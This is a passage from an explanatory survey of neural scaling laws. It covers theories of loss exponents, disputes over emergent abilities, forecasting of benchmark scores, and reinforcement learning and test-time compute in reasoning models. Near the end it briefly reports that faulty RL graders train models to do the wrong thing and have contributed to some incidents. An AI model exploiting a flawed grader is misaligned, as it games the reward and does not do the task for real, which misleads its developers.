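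This simple version predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, whatever the value of a. Hoffmann's printed exponents match that prediction, since 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data and the paper gave 0.28. Kaplan's exponents contradict it, at 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, and so do the refitted Hoffmann exponents, at 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The gaps are small enough that a different fit could reverse them. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has an agreed list of the skills in language or a count of how often text uses each one, so in practice a is chosen to fit the curve.

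Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, avoid this by working with tokens, which anyone can count. Their model predicts each token from the one before it, through a layer of limited width. They derived its loss from the width, vocabulary size and Zipf exponent, and the results closely matched experiments on two text collections. The theory makes a real prediction, but only for a model that looks back one token.

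### Redundant data and crowded networks

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, attribute the exponent to redundancy in the data. For kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, they obtain an exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/β). Here β describes how quickly the variance of the data falls from one independent direction to the next, and s describes how smooth the target function is. Less redundant data has a larger β, which gives a larger exponent.

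The formula calculates one exponent from two unknowns, s and β. Setting s to 0.15 and β to 1.5 gives 0.31, and so does setting s to 0.10 and β to 2.25. To predict the exponent for language, researchers would have to measure both unknowns for the features that a trained transformer uses. There is also a mismatch in the derivation, because Bi and Calhoun assume variances that fall as i^(−1/β), where i numbers the directions, but their next step requires i^−β.

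Another group of theories starts from the network. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is its width, and it has to represent far more than m features. It therefore stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference between features should add a loss proportional to 1/m. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore made this argument in 2025. Papers in 2026 added a term for depth, because layers that do similar work reduce error by averaging, and one for training time. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, which makes learning slow down when one token is much likelier than the rest. *Neural Scaling Universality*, by Yizhou Liu and Gore, puts the pieces together:

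L = E + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/τ^(1/3)

Here ℓ is the number of layers, τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are coefficients. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N grows as m³, so the loss from finite size falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass over the text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the loss from finite training time falls as D^(−1/3). If compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, both losses fall as C^(−1/6).

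The theory gives these exponents without input from the data, and they are close to the measured ones. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* reports a fit to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs, with all the exponents left free, that gave 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The data value is about three standard errors below a third, which may be because tokens are only roughly proportional to training time. The evidence for depth is weaker because the theory allowed an exponent of either 1 or 3, and the choice between them came from the fit. Liu also set out to explain Hoffmann's numbers, so matching them is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. However, the formula with N and D also fits Farseer, a family of models that another team designed and trained.

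### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and computes the exponent from the text. It grew out of work on artificial languages with layered grammar rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes how noise hides the correlations that reveal such rules until a learner has seen enough examples.

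Cagnetta and colleagues apply the same idea to distance. A model trained on only a little text can learn that "the" often follows "of", because the pair is common. The link between two tokens thirty places apart is much weaker, and in a small sample it is impossible to tell from coincidence. With more text, the model can use tokens from further back.

Let the correlation between tokens n places apart fade as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to Bi and Calhoun's.) The sampling noise in a corpus of P tokens is proportional to P^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable as long as it exceeds the noise, so the furthest useful distance is

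n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The extra context helps because uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the context grows. If it falls as n^−γ, putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The assumption about γ is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined data that Claude Shannon had published in 1951 on the predictability of English. Hilberg noticed that the new information in each character seemed to fall as a power of the length of the preceding text. If that pattern continues indefinitely, more context will always help predict the next character.

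| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful context should require 3.4 times as much text and remove about a fifth of the reducible loss. When the team trained transformers on increasingly large portions of each corpus, the slopes matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range.

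The team's second test is more convincing, because a single slope could match by luck. The team plotted the loss separately for predictions made with 1 token of context, 2 tokens, and so on. The raw curves were spread out because longer contexts took more data to become useful. After the team rescaled each curve by the powers of n that the theory requires, the curves nearly coincided. Moving β or γ outside a narrow range visibly worsened the match in most cases. None of the other accounts has passed a test this detailed on real text.

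This work has weak points. No corpus is large enough to count how often each long context occurs, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. That makes γ less independent of neural networks than a direct count would be, although transformers, another kind of network and a model based on counting gave consistent results. Correlations in WikiText also fade in two stages, and the team took β from the first, which ends at about 32 tokens. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the power law in Hilberg's hypothesis could be an effect of limited samples. Even with the most data, the models in Cagnetta's tests used only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of over 100,000.

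### Power laws from random walks

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) asked what happens when the data has no power laws. They joined random pairs of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 links, then produced sequences by moving from each point to a random neighbour. Most points have a similar number of links, so nothing resembles Zipf's law, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. They trained small transformers to predict the next point.

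The loss still followed a power law in both parameters and data. An exponential curve fitted worse, with a squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data. A different graph, in which the number of links per point does follow a power law, gave similar results.

The power law in data is less surprising than it looks, because predicting the walk amounts to filling in a table of probabilities. A program that just counted the moves would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, as in Bahri's variance-limited regime. The transformers' exponent was only 0.75. The power law in parameters has no similarly obvious explanation.

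The researchers then moved from random walks towards real language. They trained models on text generated from word-pair statistics, then on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally on real web pages.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from word-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
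| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall in the parameter exponent as the data becomes more complex, but nearly all of the fall comes at one step, when the next token starts to depend on more than the token before it. The exponent does not change between two-layer text and real text. Because the network design was the same throughout, the fall must come from the data.

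### Conflicts between the accounts

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) calls scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities of learning from heavy-tailed data", meaning data in which rare features make up a large share of the total. The random walks show that a scaling law can arise without heavy tails, but heavy tails may still set the exponent where they exist, as in language. Barkeshli and colleagues also leave open the possibility that power laws develop inside the network during training.

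The sharper conflict, between Cagnetta's team and Liu and Gore, is over whether the data exponent depends on the corpus. Cagnetta's team says it does, while Liu and Gore say it is a third for any ordinary text and that changing the corpus alters only the coefficients. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens and exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 fit well. Later, its predictions are more confident and the exponent rises to about a third.

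The two theories also concern different quantities. In Cagnetta's experiments, the amount of distinct text limits performance, rather than model size or training time. In a single-pass run like Hoffmann's, every extra training step also brings new text, so the loss curve can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text. Liu and Gore think the steps matter, and that developers could lower the loss by reusing text once they have enough good, varied material. Muennighoff found that repeated text gradually lost its value, which counts against a strong version of this claim. Training the same network on two large corpora with different values of γ/(2β) would be a cleaner test. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents late in training should be equal.

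### Shifting the curve or making it steeper

If the exponent is fixed, better methods can only lower the coefficient, but that would still allow breakthroughs. When reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), lowering the coefficient by 10 per cent saves 47 per cent of the compute needed to reach a given loss, and lowering it by 32 per cent saves 90 per cent.

Cagnetta's theory allows for steeper curves because it applies only to networks that quickly learn to use whatever context is within reach. Shallow networks and kernel methods cannot do this and probably have much worse exponents, so the move to deep networks may already have changed the exponent. There may also be a better class of networks. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks, which apply the same detector at every position, learn better than transformers and better than the theory suggests.

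*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a similar result outside language, from work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and building this symmetry into the network changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Language has no known symmetry as exact as those physicists know for atoms, so it is unclear what to build into a language model.

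The exponent may also depend on the optimizer. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared optimizers on a regression problem with random features. Plain gradient descent gave an exponent of about 0.12, while the natural gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the model's predictions, gave 0.31. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this carries over to large language models, where recent evidence suggests the advantage may shrink with scale. Chen and colleagues note that settings that seem minor can determine whether the Muon optimizer changes the scaling law.

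Barkeshli and colleagues argue that small networks often do badly because training fails to find good parameters, even though good parameters exist. If researchers could find the best training procedure for every model size, the power law in parameters might disappear. That would be a problem for any theory that derives the exponent from the data alone. The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs is also a problem for such theories.

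Another route is to choose training examples carefully, a technique called data pruning. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who used it to beat power-law scaling in theory and in practice. In Hutter's model, this could work because most random examples contain features that the learner already knows. If every example taught the most common feature still missing, P examples would teach P features, and the error would fall as P^−a instead of P^(−a/(1+a)). Halving the error would then take twice as many examples instead of four times as many when a = 1, and 1,024 times as many instead of 2,048 when a = 0.1.

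Someone would still have to find those examples. In the same model, collecting P different features means searching through about P^(1+a) random examples. Pruning would therefore make the curve steeper for training compute but not reduce the amount of raw text needed. Real text is also messier than this model assumes, since one passage can teach many things and nobody knows in advance which of them a language model lacks.

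Liu lists the most ambitious possible improvements. At the current exponent of a sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. If each layer built on the one before instead of averaging away errors, the exponent might rise to a fifth, and halving the loss would take 32 times the compute. Removing the slowdown caused by softmax might raise the exponent to a third, which would reduce the multiple to 8. Both changes together might raise it to a half, which would reduce the multiple to 4. These are best cases from a theory of idealised networks, and Liu is less confident about the change to softmax.

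### Where the law might end

No theory gives a model size or compute budget at which a frontier model must stop improving. Sharma and Kaplan list ways the power law could end. The data may run out, or the loss may reach its floor. The manifold may also be slightly thick, like a pancake, so that a large enough model has to start learning extra dimensions. They predict that the largest model size to follow the power law grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension d. They tested this prediction only on student networks trained to copy teacher networks, using an arbitrary low loss in place of the floor.

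Liu argues that the terms for width, depth and training time keep falling at every finite scale, which would mean that loss keeps falling towards its floor. But Liu's formula assumes that networks keep working the same way as they grow. Cagnetta's formula implies that the slope should change where the statistics of the text change. For WikiText, that could happen once models use more than about 32 tokens of context, but the experiments stopped around that point.

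*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Mathematical proofs do not settle the matter because, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), they cover linear regression, random features and some shallow networks, but not transformers or their attention mechanism. The open problems in that survey also include developing a theory of training on repeated data and finding laws that combine training compute with test-time compute.

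## Benchmark studies: whether falling loss predicts new abilities

The scaling laws and theories described so far are about loss, but people use language models to fix programs and answer questions. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and call the results downstream performance. Benchmark scores have been much harder to forecast than GPT-4's loss was.

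### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On such a task, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then they do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among these abilities. Researchers could not have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models, so Wei and colleagues asked whether further scaling would produce more.

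In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how the benchmarks were scored. A benchmark that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can show a jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

If a model must get 20 independent steps right to complete a task, and it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. The loss per step is −ln p, so this probability equals e^(−20 × loss per step).

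| Accuracy on each step | Loss per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 makes success on the whole task about 31 times as likely. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. At a per-step accuracy of 0.70, the model completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. It will therefore most likely score zero on a benchmark of 100 such tasks, and a graph of the scores would be flat even while the skill was improving.

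Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted earlier results using continuous measures such as loss. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves across model families but accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

Their reply explains the shape of the curves, but it doesn't make the abilities less surprising to someone who needs the whole task done. A program with one wrong line may not run, so the rise from 1 to 36 per cent changes what people can use the model for. To forecast that rise, a researcher would need to know how many steps the task has, how often small models get each one right, and whether a model can notice and repair its own mistakes. Average loss on web text does not contain this information. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is about whether a measure captures mastery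 of the task, as well as about the measure's mathematical form.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested whether abilities seem to appear suddenly only because accuracy scores each answer as right or wrong. They used two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and scored models at intermediate points in training by accuracy and by two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). All three measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

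Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This is a better definition than one based on size, since Chinchilla predicted text better than the much larger Gopher. But it doesn't help anyone find the loss threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

A few tasks have thresholds that no scoring method could remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Real jumps can therefore happen, but it is unknown how many ordinary abilities have such a strict requirement.

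Chance also affects whether a skill appears suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. With some seeds, a skill appeared suddenly as the models grew, while with others it improved steadily. The probability of learning the skill can change smoothly with scale even though each model either learns it or fails to.

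Suppose a small model has a 20 per cent chance of learning a skill and a large one has an 80 per cent chance. A developer who trains one of each has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the skill only in the large model, a 32 per cent chance of seeing no difference, and a 4 per cent chance of seeing it only in the small model. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so they usually see only one of these outcomes. The evidence for this account comes from toy models and from language models with some of their parameters reset, because training many large models from scratch was too expensive. If the account also holds for frontier models, developers can at best forecast how likely a model is to learn some abilities.

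### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that much of the difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores comes from comparing the model's preference for one option with its preference for a few others. They studied five families of models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute at each step of the scoring.

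Marking starts with the probability the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written. A program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It marks the answer correct if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the rescaling, it was above 0.75 for only about 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

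The rescaling does so much damage because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models improve. Suppose a small model gives 2 per cent of its probability to the correct option and 1 per cent to the most tempting wrong one. A larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer belongs there, and gives them 10 and 12 per cent. Its loss on the correct option is lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.9, but only the small model answers correctly.

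To forecast the score, researchers would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for those probabilities might be possible. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore predictability, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 reply, since a continuous measure can be just as hard to forecast as an all-or-nothing one. Averaging across benchmarks helps more. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues in which combining dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends than individual tasks did.

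### Forecasting scores from the training budget

OpenAI had some success predicting GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the model's code. The company averaged the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, fitted a power law to the results from smaller models, and extrapolated to about a thousand times more compute. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent, so the average reflects progress on a hard problem long before a model can solve it reliably.

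However, the method works only on problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. It also forecasts average performance across problems, not performance on each one. In its account of GPT-4, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reports that performance on an individual problem can get worse as models grow.

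Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, extended the approach to twelve benchmarks. Earlier forecasters, including Meta's Llama 3 team, had usually worked in two stages. They predicted a quantity such as the loss on correct answers from the training budget, and then predicted accuracy from that quantity. Any error in the first stage carried over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training compute, C:

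−log Q = A/C^α

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula is a power law applied to the logarithm of accuracy, and it produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if a model's accuracy is 5 per cent and α is 0.3, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise its accuracy to 22, 47, 69 and 83 per cent. On multiple-choice tests, the team first subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the rest, so that 70 per cent on a test with four options counted as 60 per cent.

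The team ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A more flexible formula with a bend in it missed by 2.5 points on average, though it did better on several benchmarks.

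These are small errors, but 6.7 times is a short extrapolation compared with OpenAI's thousandfold one. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which isn't true of a benchmark with wrong answers in its key, though the team offers a version with a lower ceiling. More importantly, the team excluded runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. The fit therefore begins after an ability has appeared, so it can forecast how quickly a model that solves some maths problems will learn to solve more, but not when a model that solves none will start.

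### What models of a given size can attain

Apple's models all had the same basic design and had only been pretrained. The models people use have also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which differ between developers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the best score developers could be expected to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves.

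For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary meant to have 98 per cent of models on or below it, so that a few outliers would not set the limit. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimated the attainable score at 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems.

They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Too many of the new models beat the boundary on maths and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Base models fall well short of the boundary on both of these tests, so improvements in later training have more room to raise the score. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, base models are already close to the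 boundary.

This is useful for planning, but three months is not long in this field. The boundary also depends less on compute than one might expect. A simpler method that ignored compute and used the same boundary for every model had an average error only about a quarter higher on the new models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training method could raise the boundary for the same compute, which they would discover afterwards, when too many models scored above it.

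*Observational* scaling laws, which researchers fit to models that others have trained, have a similar weakness on tasks left out of the fit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tests one on 19 held-out subtasks. The law relies mainly on a single overall capability score, which accounts for 76 per cent of the variation between models in one test. Its average squared error was 0.91 on the data used for fitting and 1.47 on test data. A rival method had a lower test error, 1.16, but it also did worse on test data than on the fitting data.

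### The abilities OpenAI found at each loss

In November 2026 Pachocki matched abilities to the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. At a loss of about 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, they could write useful intermediate steps, known as chains of thought. At about 0.76, they could do new mathematics.

Small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long text, as they do in the 20-step task. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent between fluent conversation and new mathematics. Over 100 tokens, though, a reduction of 0.23 in the loss makes the correct text about ten billion times as probable.

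Pachocki's list does not mean that a given loss always brings the same abilities. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

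| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, just past the level that Pachocki links to useful chains of thought. Only o1 was a reasoning model, and it scored 15.5 points higher. A low enough loss may be necessary for an ability but not sufficient. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

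Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026). Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release, whereas release date would have made no difference if loss alone determined ability. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent of the 13.3 points. The sample is small, and Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the closed models at the frontier.

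Some critics also question OpenAI's measurements. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the company's loss curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Another objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results count against this objection, because measuring loss on web pages instead of code hardly changed the estimate.

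Even an accurate loss curve would not have let anyone predict the loss at which particular abilities would appear. A commenter in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* had already made this point about an older measure, bits per character on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The commenter described a model scoring 0.95 as a toy, one scoring 0.90 as largely useless and one scoring 0.80 as useful, and saw nothing in the numbers to explain the difference. By this account, researchers at OpenAI might have believed in scaling in 2015, but they could not have known that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters.

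Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to foresee which abilities will come with a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, went further. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's graph. The successful forecasts, OpenAI's HumanEval prediction and Apple's fits, do not contradict this because both started from tasks that smaller models could already sometimes do.

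## Experiments with reasoning models: scaling by reinforcement learning and by thinking longer

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. GPT-4o solved about 12 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students. The full o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each, although its pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The improvement surprised many experts, but researchers had published most of the ideas behind it by 2022.

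### Ingredients from 2021 and 2022

A transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it cannot use more computation on a long problem than on an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and build on earlier tokens.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models would write such steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 18 to 57 per cent on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, without further training. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained little or did worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

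A long solution also has more places to go wrong. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI worked on this problem by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and labelling each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the language model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier did slightly better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Sampling more solutions improved accuracy up to about 400. Beyond that, accuracy fell because the samples usually included a wrong solution that the verifier rated as correct.

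In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. The model attempted each problem with written reasoning, and they kept the attempts that reached the right answer. When it failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept and repeated the process with the improved model. On a set of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as one 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

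In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far training can replace thinking during play, using the board game Hex, where both are easy to vary. He trained programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until there was no search left to remove. This ratio held across a wide range of compute budgets. Search has to be repeated in every game, so extra compute is better used on search if the program will play only a few games and on training if it will play millions.

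Unlike the board game Hex, language has no exact rules for which moves are legal or who has won. In 2022 nobody knew whether one simple method would keep improving a language model's reasoning as developers used more compute.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

OpenAI says it trained its o-series models with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", but it has not published the procedure. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that around 2023 or 2024 OpenAI began to train its base models with a mixture of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. Other developers have published their methods in detail. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method.

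Each training step in the main experiments uses 48 maths problems with known answers. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program sets each attempt's reward by comparing its final answer with the known one.

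Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. This difference from the average is called the advantage. Training adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps one batch from changing the model too much. The updated model writes the next set of attempts.

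The model learns to reason without being shown how. Useful habits, such as checking a result by a different route, appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so training strengthens them over many batches. This is an inefficient way to learn because every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it belongs to a harmless mistake or to the step that solved the problem.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16. At one success in 20 tries, the chance is 56 per cent. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. The model also learns little from problems it almost always solves, so Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that it solves at least 90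 per cent of the time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration of scaling by reinforcement learning in January 2025, with a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its base model without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts. During training the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to re-examine its earlier steps. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute that DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

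The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in maths and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same speedup. Developers also have to build environments, which are the tasks and their graders, and a faulty grader trains the model to do the wrong thing. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

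### What thinking longer buys

OpenAI published two charts with o1. One plotted the model's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. On both, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor. The horizontal axes had no numbers, so outsiders could not tell how much compute OpenAI had used. Neither trend can continue for ever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

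A model can use more compute on an answer by writing one longer chain of thought, or by writing many attempts and choosing among them by vote or with a verifier. On the same AIME problems, o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. The last method used more than a thousand times as much compute as a single attempt and removed about three quarters of the errors.

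The best way to use extra thinking time depends on how hard the problem is. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared two methods on competition maths problems. One searched among candidate solutions using a verifier that graded individual steps, and the other had the model revise its own answer repeatedly. Revision suited the easier problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track, while harder problems needed some search among different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many independent attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra thinking could improve accuracy more than using a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems it barely helped, and more pretraining was more effective.

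OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after the o1 preview. *o3 oh my* reports that o3 scored 87.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78 per cent for o1. Its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, was more surprising. François Chollet, who created the test, noted that language models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent on it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), he reported that o3 scored 75.7 per cent and called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase".

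OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so part of the jump may have come from familiarity with the format. A version that used 172 times as much compute scored 87.5 per cent, making about half as many errors. Longer thinking can help a model avoid many mistakes, but these results suggest that the returns fall quickly once it gets most problems right.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

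When Khatri and colleagues began their study, developers were increasing RL compute by a factor of ten from one model to the next without any equivalent of Kaplan's or Hoffmann's laws. The team, at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths. Every 100 training steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They fitted this curve:

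R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

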